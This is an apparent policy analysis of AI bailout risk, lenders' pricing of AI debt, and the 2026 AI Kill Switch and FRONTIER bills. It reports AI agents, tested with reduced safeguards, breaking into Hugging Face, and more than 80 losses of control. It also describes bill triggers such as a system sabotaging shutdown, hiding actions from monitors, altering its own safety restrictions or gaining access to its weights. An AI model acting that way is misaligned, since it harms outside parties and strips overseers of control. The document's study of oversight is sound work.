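Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also count a White House document on liability for cybersecurity incidents as a giveaway. They say it protects AI developers from damages over attacks such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other accounts describe the document differently, and it concerns safety failures.

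The document came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up in October 2026 to recommend how the government should oversee AI. It encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies that suffer a cyberattack because AI overwhelmed their defences, according to Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a summary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the document also called for agencies to offer at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The task force also wanted clearer reporting rules, and more protection from punitive action for operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

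According to these accounts, the relief goes mainly to the companies under attack. In the July incident, it would go to Hugging Face and not to OpenAI. The task force only made recommendations, so each agency decides whether to follow them. Even if an agency holds back its own enforcement, injured customers can still sue.

It is still somewhat unclear who qualifies. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report relaying Bloomberg, said the aim was to encourage AI companies themselves to report serious incidents, and that agencies might extend the limits beyond 12 months. It called this a change from October, when the same task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report and fix incidents. If an agency let a developer claim relief by reporting an attack that its own system had carried out,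 Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's reading would be closer to the truth. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, took the opposite position in October. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

Even relief for victims can weaken the incentive to prevent attacks. Suppose a power company can spend 3 on better defences that would save it 5 on average, 3 in penalties and 2 in its own repairs. If it expects regulators to forgive the penalties, the defences save it only 2, so it does better not to buy them. But a company that fears punishment may hide an attack that others could have learned from. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the task force met that day to discuss ways for infrastructure operators to come forward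 "without fear of legal consequences". Granting temporary relief in exchange for reports is reasonable if agencies insist on the good-faith condition and let the relief expire.

None of this would help an AI company pay its lenders.

### Are some AI companies too important to fail?

Sacks and Albergotti argue that the service matters rather than the company, since OpenAI's customers could switch to a competitor if it closed. Albergotti adds that a technology company is mainly a group of talented people, and that its failure is useful because they move to other firms. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, almost all the staff said they would leave for Microsoft. Albergotti thinks no technology company is "too big to fail", and that OpenAI should disappear like earlier start-ups if its customers stop paying.

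Sacks's claim that other companies will take a failed one's place assumes that they survive its failure. Silicon Valley Bank was replaceable too, but officials protected its depositors because they feared for other banks. Leicht accepts that the country needs AI and not OpenAI in particular, but he finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail without damaging the rest of the industry, since so many companies and governments have made deals with it and investors treat it as a stand-in for the whole industry. A president who takes pride in the stock market would also feel pressure to act.

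The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes, reaches a similar conclusion on national security grounds. He argues that if politicians describe the AI race with China as a matter of survival, public money is a natural result.

Leicht nevertheless thinks a bailout unlikely. He argues that governments rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic value, and that OpenAI employs few people, most of them in a state that rarely decides elections. The carmakers rescued in 2009 employed many workers in Michigan, a swing state. The government rescued Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces needed it, but a crash in AI would itself cast doubt on claims about AI's strategic value. AI is also unpopular with voters. Much of the money is still only promised, and existing data centres could serve other users.

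That last point is less certain than the others. Horowitz argues that the dot-com crash at least left behind fibre-optic networks, while AI chips lose value far faster than the buildings around them. Leicht himself wants someone to research how the computing power would be used after a crash.

Lenders to AI companies also cannot withdraw their money as quickly as bank depositors can. A holder of a CoreWeave bond due in 2031 can sell it but cannot demand repayment next week. CoreWeave has to repay its debts as they fall due, with $4.4 billion due by the end of 2026 and $6.2 billion in 2027, according to another German market report, *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt*. Officials would probably have months to act instead of a weekend, enough time for a bankruptcy court to reorganise the debts or for Congress to vote. WorldCom, a telecommunications company that had borrowed heavily in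 the dot-com boom, went bankrupt in 2002, but its network kept running.

The systemic risk exception applies only to insured banks, so it does not cover an AI company. It could still matter if losses on AI debt caused a bank to fail. Officials could then protect the bank's depositors and let the AI company's lenders take their losses, though that would be harder if many large banks held the same debt.

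In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Matthew Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for rescue. His advice makes sense even for someone who finds Leicht persuasive, because a country where bailouts are unlikely loses little by ruling them out. A plan for an orderly bankruptcy would make the refusal easier to believe. But the least-cost rule for banks shows the limit of this approach, since officials who fear a wider collapse will look for an exception.

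### What borrowing costs show

If lenders expected a rescue, they would charge AI companies less than the risk of failure warrants. Under the earlier formula for banks, lenders want extra interest of about p × (1 − q) × L, where q is the chance of a rescue. The price of default insurance would also fall, because the insurance pays nothing if the government covers the debt.

Calm markets are a poor test of whether investors expect a government rescue, as they were for banks. Insurance on Oracle's debt cost less than 80 basis points a year in late 2025, which is consistent with investors trusting either Oracle to repay or the government to step in. The strain of November 2026 is better evidence.

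| Company | Price of default insurance, basis points a year | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million of debt | Chance of default within five years implied by the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,314 | $1,314,000 | 67% |
| SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI | 501 | $501,000 | 34% |
| Oracle | 356 | $356,000 | 26% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | 93.7 | $93,700 | 8% |

The prices come from *KI-Schulden* and date from November 25, except Alphabet's, which is from November 20. The last column assumes that lenders would lose 60 percent in a default. For CoreWeave, 13.14 percent divided by 0.6 gives a yearly default rate of about 22 percent. The chance of default over five years is then 1 − e^(−5 × 0.219), or about 67 percent, close to the 68 percent Westbrook reported for Reuters in *ＡＩ関連企業のＣＤＳ保証料率上昇、キャッシュフローに懸念*.

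The 22 percent is p × (1 − q), the chance that CoreWeave fails and nobody saves its lenders. If lenders saw a 50 percent chance of a rescue, the failure rate would have to be about 44 percent a year, giving the company about a one in nine chance of lasting five years. The price therefore suggests that lenders expect little help, unless they think CoreWeave is far more likely to fail than the 68 percent implies.

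This reasoning is rough. Investors demand extra compensation for bearing uncertain losses, so these prices overstate the risk of default. Few people would believe that Alphabet, with $265 billion in cash and securities, has an 8 percent chance of default. *KI-Schulden* also warns that few people trade insurance against any single company's default, so a handful of deals can move the price.

Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia provides a small natural test of whether investors expect a government rescue. The board reinstated him under pressure from the president, which showed investors how far the administration would go for the industry's leading company. Technology shares rose, and CoreWeave's gained 22 percent that Monday. But Westbrook found no similar relief in the credit market, where the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave reached records on Wednesday. Insurance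 on Nvidia's own debt was also at a record, and the rating agency S&P had put the company's credit rating under review. Lenders do not seem to have taken the president's help for a chief executive as a promise to pay debts. Shareholders may gain from favourable policy even without a rescue, so a rise in share prices is weak evidence that they expect one.

A better test would follow the price of insurance on Oracle's and CoreWeave's debt hour by hour from November 5 to 7, 2025. If investors took Friar's remark seriously, the price should have fallen after she spoke and risen after the denials. Researchers could also compare AI borrowers with similarly indebted companies in industries that nobody expects the government to save, as they have compared large banks with small ones. Journalists reporting on the late 2026 prices did not try to separate investors' fear of failure from their hope of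 a rescue.

Prices for Oracle and CoreWeave are also a poor guide to OpenAI, whose lenders might expect more generous treatment from the government. OpenAI's planned share sale would require it to publish accounts, and investors could then compare its borrowing costs with its finances. CoreWeave's repayments are due sooner. If the company cannot make them and officials do not intervene, lenders will have better evidence of the government's intentions than what Sacks wrote in November 2025.

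## The AI emergency powers proposed in Congress in 2026

The two main AI emergency bills of 2026 deal with safety failure, and both would let a cabinet secretary order a developer to restrict or switch off a dangerous system. Neither would help a company that ran out of money. Because these certifications would impose orders on the firm, whereas the bank certification protects people from losses, moral hazard would come mainly from terms attached to the order, such as compensation for a shutdown or immunity from lawsuits.

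Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same month.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply only to companies that offer an AI system to others and meet two financial tests. The computing power behind the system must cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A company in its first year of large sales could therefore be exempt. The Homeland Security Secretary would update the definitions within 90 days and then annually,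 so the thresholds could change.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop running a system, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated set of measures for use when an incident looks likely:

- slowing the system, or limiting its users or computing power
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
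- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, which is why the last item on the list matters. Officials can more easily switch off a model that runs hospital systems if the hospitals have something else to use, much as a resolution plan makes it easier to close a bank.

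The power to issue emergency orders depends on a "covered incident", which must happen outside structured testing. Any one of four events would qualify:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
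- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model.

Only the second event requires any harm. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the bill's text, a model that hid one action from its monitor would be enough to trigger that power. This lets officials act early, but they could also issue orders over minor faults. The main safeguard is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

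The procedure has these steps:

1. The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to act. The order can range from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and records, notifies users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied. Officials check this through an audit or inspection.
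4. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, and a failure to answer counts as a refusal.
5. The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days.

The Secretary must also report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no end date for the order. A company that broke the bill's ordinary rules could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The Attorney General could also sue to enforce the rules.

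It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released, and treats the bill as covering only systems offered to outsiders. That reading may be wrong, because OpenAI would probably qualify through its other products, and the definition of a covered system doesn't mention release. The bill's exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle to coverage. The bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in "a controlled environment", and officials could argue that agents attacking another company had left it. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

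### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and imposes more duties on them as they grow.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report incidents, publish information on new models, obey emergency orders |
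| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor |

The emergency power applies at every tier, so it could reach a start-up that had sold nothing. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk must come from the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

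The bill's harm threshold is far higher than the Kill Switch Act's, but the harm need not have happened yet. The bill does not count falls in share value as property damage, so a stock market crash could not justify an order. Officials could not use the power to manage an AI company's financial failure.

Orders come in two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, but must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

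If the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, the developer has until March 11 to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days, until April 10, to rule. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, although the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision. The provisional order lapses on April 15 at the latest. A final order issued on April 14 would last until July 13, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

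No court could review the provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose the use of its model for about six weeks before a judge considered whether the evidence justified the order. The federal district court in Washington could then set aside the final order, but only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. The developer could also ask the Secretary at any time to lift the order, and would get an answer within 14 days.

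Violating an emergency order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Breaking the assessment rules could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who opt in could enforce this penalty alongside the federal Attorney General, according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026).

The FRONTIER Act would also be the only legal route for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such action only if it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act, which the Kill Switch Act does not do. If Congress passed both as written, Homeland Security could still respond to an incident that had already happened, but a developer could challenge an order based largely on the danger of a future catastrophe.

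### Licensed assessors and their immunity

A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, an outside assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The assessor would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, both for internal use and for released models. It would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the assessor would say whether the fixes were enough. If the assessor thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

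Assessors are the only private parties that would get immunity under either bill. Nobody could sue a licensed assessor for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, and an assessor that had followed its legal duties could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

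If an assessor carelessly approved a model that later caused $5 billion of damage to power networks and injured nobody, the utilities could sue the developer but not the assessor. Without this immunity, few organisations might accept the work, since one claim could bankrupt them. But the developer chooses the assessor, which gives the assessor a commercial reason to be lenient, and immunity removes one reason to be strict.

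The threat of losing its licence would replace some of that pressure on an assessor. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the fault, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This would give assessors a reason to report problems early. It would work only if officials were willing to revoke licences, which would be hard if there were just two or three assessors.

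### Who would bear the costs

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a company for losses caused by an order | No provision | No provision |
| Protection from lawsuits for a company that complies | No provision | No provision for developers |
| Cost of containing an incident | No provision | No provision |
| Compensation for victims | No provision | No provision |
| Duty to report incidents | Within 15 days of learning of one | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, or 24 hours if it threatens life |

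Ordinary law applies where the bills have no provision. A company ordered to shut down a system would lose sales and have to pay its own engineers to do the work. Customers who depended on the system could sue, although their contracts might excuse a company that was obeying the government. Victims could sue the developer, but they would recover only part of their losses if it could not pay the full judgment. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from creating new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable state laws, which should include the negligence law that most victims would rely on.

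Neither bill guarantees a developer a payment or a legal shield, or rules them out. A company could argue in court that a long shutdown amounted to the government taking its property, and Congress could approve money after a disaster, as it did for the airlines in 2001. Developers might reasonably expect some help if the government shut down a system that much of the economy used.

Reporting is the weakest part of both bills, because a report could lead to a costly order. Suppose a company takes in $100 million a day from a model, and reporting an incident would lead to a 30-day shutdown, costing it $3 billion in revenue. Under the Kill Switch Act, staying silent for 30 days after the deadline would cost at most $60 million in penalties, even if officials were certain to find out. Under the FRONTIER Act, the maximum of $1 million a day for a single violation would come to $30 million. Lost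 revenue overstates the loss of profit, and a company caught hiding an incident could also face lawsuits and lose customers, but the penalties alone would not make a large company report. The Kill Switch Act tells officials to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a penalty, but a discount on $60 million adds little incentive to report.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem by also drawing on reports from people other than the developer. Assessors would have to report imminent dangers, and members of the public, presumably including the company's own staff, could report incidents confidentially. The Act also counts loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, with no general exclusion for testing, so it would be more likely to cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

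### Compared with the bank exception

| | Bank exception | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | Two boards, by two-thirds votes, and the Treasury Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Whom the decision-maker consults | The President | Commerce Secretary and Director of National Intelligence | Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Condition | A closed bank, and a threat to the economy | An incident that has already happened | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
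| Speed | About two days in March 2023 | No waiting period | Provisional order takes effect on delivery |
| Notice to Congress | Within three days | Report with no deadline | Within three days |
| Review afterwards | GAO | Appeals court, if the company asks | Hearing, then courts, if the developer asks |
| Recovery of government costs | Special assessment on banks | None | None for emergency orders |

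The AI bills let one secretary act and leave most of the checking until later, while the bank law requires most of it first. This difference is partly justified. A bank rescue has few determined opponents at the time, since depositors gain and other banks pay only later, so the law has to make rescues harder to approve. An AI order immediately costs one company a great deal, which gives it a strong reason to challenge the order.

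Nobody has a similar right to challenge a secretary who decides not to act. Residents near Three Mile Island at least had a public hearing. People threatened by an AI system could report an incident under the FRONTIER Act, but neither bill would let them demand a decision. If officials hesitated to switch off a model because too many businesses relied on it, the procedures would do little to reveal that its developer had become too important to stop.

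The FRONTIER Act requires GAO to report yearly on the market for assessors, but not on emergency orders. Unlike the bank law, neither bill requires a study of whether the orders, or the expectation of them, have changed how carefully developers behave. Congress would probably need such a study most if it later added money or immunity.

The proposed AI powers include no special assessment because officials who order a shutdown, unlike those who approve a bank rescue, do not pay out money that they would need to recover. They would have some costs, such as inspections, but the FRONTIER Act's fees on large developers would cover only the registration system.

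### After the November elections

By early December 2026 neither bill had become law. The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November 18, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3. Any bill not passed by then would die and have to be reintroduced.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Its sponsors may no longer agree on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and add audit duties for developers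 whose AI systems help build new models. None of these reported changes would pay developers or protect them from lawsuits. Trahan published a summary on November 19 but had not released the text of the new bill a week later.

Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Before the elections, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, though some Republicans may support new rules. The law firm Crowell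 & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects pressure for frontier safety laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

Several other proposals would also restrict developers:

- **A Senate kill switch bill.** Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned one in September, when there was no timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.
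- **A ban on superintelligence.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Both were in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.
- **Federal charters.** Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed licensing AI companies on the model of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes this as a framework, not yet a bill.
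- **A bipartisan safety outline.** Sara Jacobs's office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced it on November 19.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted its own bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to order it, and no other agency could suspend one. The danger would have to meet roughly the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's order would add an independent check before a model is halted, as the bank law does, but it could also slow the response to a model already causing harm. The summary mentions no payment or immunity for developers.

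Negotiators could still add money or immunity to the proposals. According to Lau and colleagues, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to combine mandatory incident reports and a power to halt dangerous models with rules on AI liability. Such rules could make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, or limit what they owe in exchange for obeying orders.

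## How an AI emergency regime could change developers' safety decisions

Neither AI bill would pay developers, but they may still expect government help after a disaster. Trout's 2025 article on insurance treats this expectation as a form of charity hazard, because governments cannot credibly rule out such help and often don't charge for it.

### When a developer could count on help

Trout thinks charity hazard needs at least two conditions in frontier AI:

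- An AI catastrophe would be large enough to force an emergency response.
- Officials would see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that they would prop it up afterwards.

He considers the danger large enough until researchers can rule out more of the catastrophes experts warn about, such as AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. He also thinks officials are increasingly likely to see the industry as critical, because administrations of both parties already do.

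Both conditions concern the whole industry, but a developer's choices depend on what would happen to that developer. Charity hazard therefore also requires some of the help to reach the company that caused the accident. The government could instead protect the industry by helping competitors take over the failed company's customers, while letting the company's shareholders lose everything. The prospect of help would then give the company no reason to take less care.

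Trout points out that the government could help in ways other than a bailout, such as containing the accident, paying relief to victims, or offering favourable loans and contracts so that the industry recovers faster. He adds that anyone who expects an AI disaster to provoke a regulatory backlash should be less inclined to expect a bailout, since the two partly exclude each other. How much they do so depends on the kind of help.

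| Help from the government | What the developer saves | Could it happen during a backlash? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency teams that contain the accident | The cost of its own response, and harm it would have to pay for | Easily |
| Relief for victims | Claims that victims no longer bring | Easily |
| Favourable loans or contracts | Part of its lost business | With difficulty |
| Rescue of an insolvent company | Losses of its owners or lenders | Hardly |

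Officials can fine a company while sending engineers to clean up after it. A developer that expects public anger should doubt that officials would save its shareholders, but it could still count on them to limit the damage.

Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in which the responsible companies were known, and found little sign of government charity. The companies still relied on the government's emergency services and money during the response, even if they eventually paid the government back.

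Repayment may also not cover the cost of staying prepared. Suppose the government spends $100 million a year on emergency teams and needs them once in 20 years, for a response that costs another $500 million. If it bills the company only for the response, it recovers $500 million of the $2.5 billion it has spent. Trout suggests that private insurers could take over some of this work, as they do under the Price-Anderson Act by standing ready to send claims staff and pay immediate relief.

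### What a developer can lose

A developer's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. If a company worth $50 billion causes $200 billion of harm, it is judgment-proof for the other $150 billion, which falls on victims, their insurers and the public whether or not officials rescue anyone.

Emergency aid makes a developer's owners less careful only if it reduces their own loss, which here is the first $50 billion of the harm. If the government paid victims the remaining $150 billion, the owners would be no better off, because they would already have lost everything.

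Trout asked whether developers could pay a sudden $20 billion bill, which he takes to be the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but that it would probably bankrupt many start-ups. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose investors might provide the money or might leave.

His figures date from 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. In June 2026 they valued it at more than $850 billion. Victims still might not be able to collect, because a valuation reflects profits that investors hope for, and a catastrophe could erase them. Much of a young developer's value is in its algorithms, its reputation and the skills of its staff, who can leave for a competitor, so creditors recover less from it than from a company that owns factories.

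Trout concludes that moral hazard is not the AI industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident. He thinks the race for customers, overconfident founders, and the fact that safety research benefits competitors as much as the company paying for it are at least as important.

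This argument rests on intuition, and Trout himself cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that companies with few assets take less care. But he has a good reason to think the race matters. Owners of a failed company lose its future profits as well as its assets, which should make them careful. A start-up that is losing money may fear falling behind a competitor more than it fears a rare accident, so the same fear of failure can lead it to spend less on safety.

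### A safety measure worth buying

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion can spend $0.4 billion on a safety measure that cuts the chance of an accident causing $200 billion of harm by one percentage point. Society gains 1 percent of $200 billion, or $2 billion. The developer's owners can lose only $50 billion, so they gain $0.5 billion. They still buy the measure because that is more than it costs.

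Now suppose the owners are sure that officials would rescue the company after the accident and save half its value. They would lose $25 billion instead of $50 billion, so the measure is worth only $0.25 billion to them, and they don't pay for it.

Finally, suppose officials can also suspend the developer's models after lesser incidents, and each suspension costs the company $10 billion. The same measure makes such an incident five percentage points less likely, which is worth another $0.5 billion. The owners now gain $0.75 billion in all, so they buy the measure despite the expected rescue.

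| What the owners expect | Their average gain from the measure | Do they pay $0.4 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| No rescue | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| A rescue that saves half the company | $0.25 billion | No |
| The same rescue, plus suspensions after lesser incidents | $0.75 billion | Yes |

Even an uncertain rescue can change the owners' decision. If they think a rescue has probability q, their gain without suspensions is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5q) billion dollars, which is less than the price when q is above 0.4.

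Expecting a rescue changes the owners' decisions only on safety measures that cost between $0.25 billion and $0.5 billion. They would refuse a $1 billion measure even if they expected no help, although society would gain twice what it costs. In this example, the limit on what owners can lose removes $1.5 billion of the incentive to take care, and the expected rescue removes another $0.25 billion, so ruling out rescues would solve only the smaller part of the problem.

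A larger company would behave differently. Alphabet has $265 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover the whole cost of the accident, so without a rescue its owners would gain the full $2 billion.

Suspensions help deter risk-taking because the company can afford the losses they cause. Its owners bear all of a $10 billion loss, but only a quarter of a $200 billion one. Suspending companies after small incidents can therefore make them more careful when the threat of ruinous lawsuits does not.

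### Limits of the example

The suspensions work here because the same measure prevents both small incidents and catastrophes. Better monitoring of AI agents might prevent both. A measure that only stops a model from helping to design a biological weapon might not affect everyday incidents, in which case the threat of suspension would give a company no extra reason to adopt it.

A company can also avoid a suspension by hiding the incident. Suppose a lesser incident has a 5 percent chance of happening without the measure, and officials would discover one hidden incident in five. Hiding then saves the company 80 percent of $0.5 billion, or $0.4 billion. Buying the measure leaves it with $0.75 billion minus the price, or $0.35 billion, so the company does better by skipping the measure and hiding any incident.

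Officials could reverse this result by discovering more than three in ten hidden incidents. If they discovered only one in five, they would need a penalty of more than $5 billion for each one they found. The AI bills' fines for failing to report an incident for a month are only tens of millions of dollars, so inspectors and confidential reports from staff would probably work better than higher fines.

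Other companies may also help keep an incident quiet. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both began to come out. Trout describes how other nuclear operators pressed the two sides to settle before the public learned more. The operators feared for the whole industry's reputation, a concern that had already led them to inspect one another.

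Developers might doubt that officials would issue the orders. If officials suspended models after fewer than three in ten of the incidents that justified it, the expected saving from avoiding suspension would be less than $0.15 billion. That saving and the $0.25 billion from the catastrophe would together be less than the price of the measure. Officials may also be reluctant to suspend a company that seems too important to fail, so the threat would be weakest for the companies most likely to expect a rescue.

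Finally, a developer may leave containment to the state. Suppose an emergency team would cost it $0.2 billion and save it $0.3 billion on average by stopping incidents early. If officials would stop half of those incidents anyway, the team would save the developer only $0.15 billion, so the developer would not set one up. Developers are less likely to rely on the state in this way with AI than with an oil spill, because officials would need the developer's engineers and access to its systems. The AI Kill Switch Act would also make covered companies keep the ability to shut their systems down, but a shutdown would not undo damage a system had already done to other people's computers.

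### What the 2026 incidents cost the developers

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing two models with reduced safety restrictions (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). Hugging Face did much of the containment itself. Commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers to review more than 17,000 actions by the agents.

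Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help researchers build better defences, and for complete records of what the agents had done. He did not sue, and told CNN that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long court fight with the largest AI developers, according to the Russian report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He described the talks as good but did not say whether OpenAI had agreed.

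Even if OpenAI provided everything he asked for, the $100 million would be about 0.01 percent of its $850 billion valuation. Liability can deter a developer only if victims are willing to sue, and the main victim here had reasons to stay on good terms with the much larger company that harmed it.

A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in California on September 29 (Atkins, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, 2026). Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from the company (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026).

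California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it misled the public about its safety and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate controls. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July.

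Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, and cites the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if a court counted every misleading statement or every affected user separately. No court had ruled on the claims when he sued.

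A court order could cost OpenAI more than the fines. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force the company to add monitoring systems and secure its test environments. In effect, Bonta is using existing state law to seek some of the controls that the federal bills would require, though the process could take years.

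His complaint also suggests that companies may keep incidents quiet. It says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's Vietnamese report *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026). If so, officials learned of most of the incidents only by asking. The figures don't show that OpenAI hid the others deliberately, and some may have been too minor to publish.

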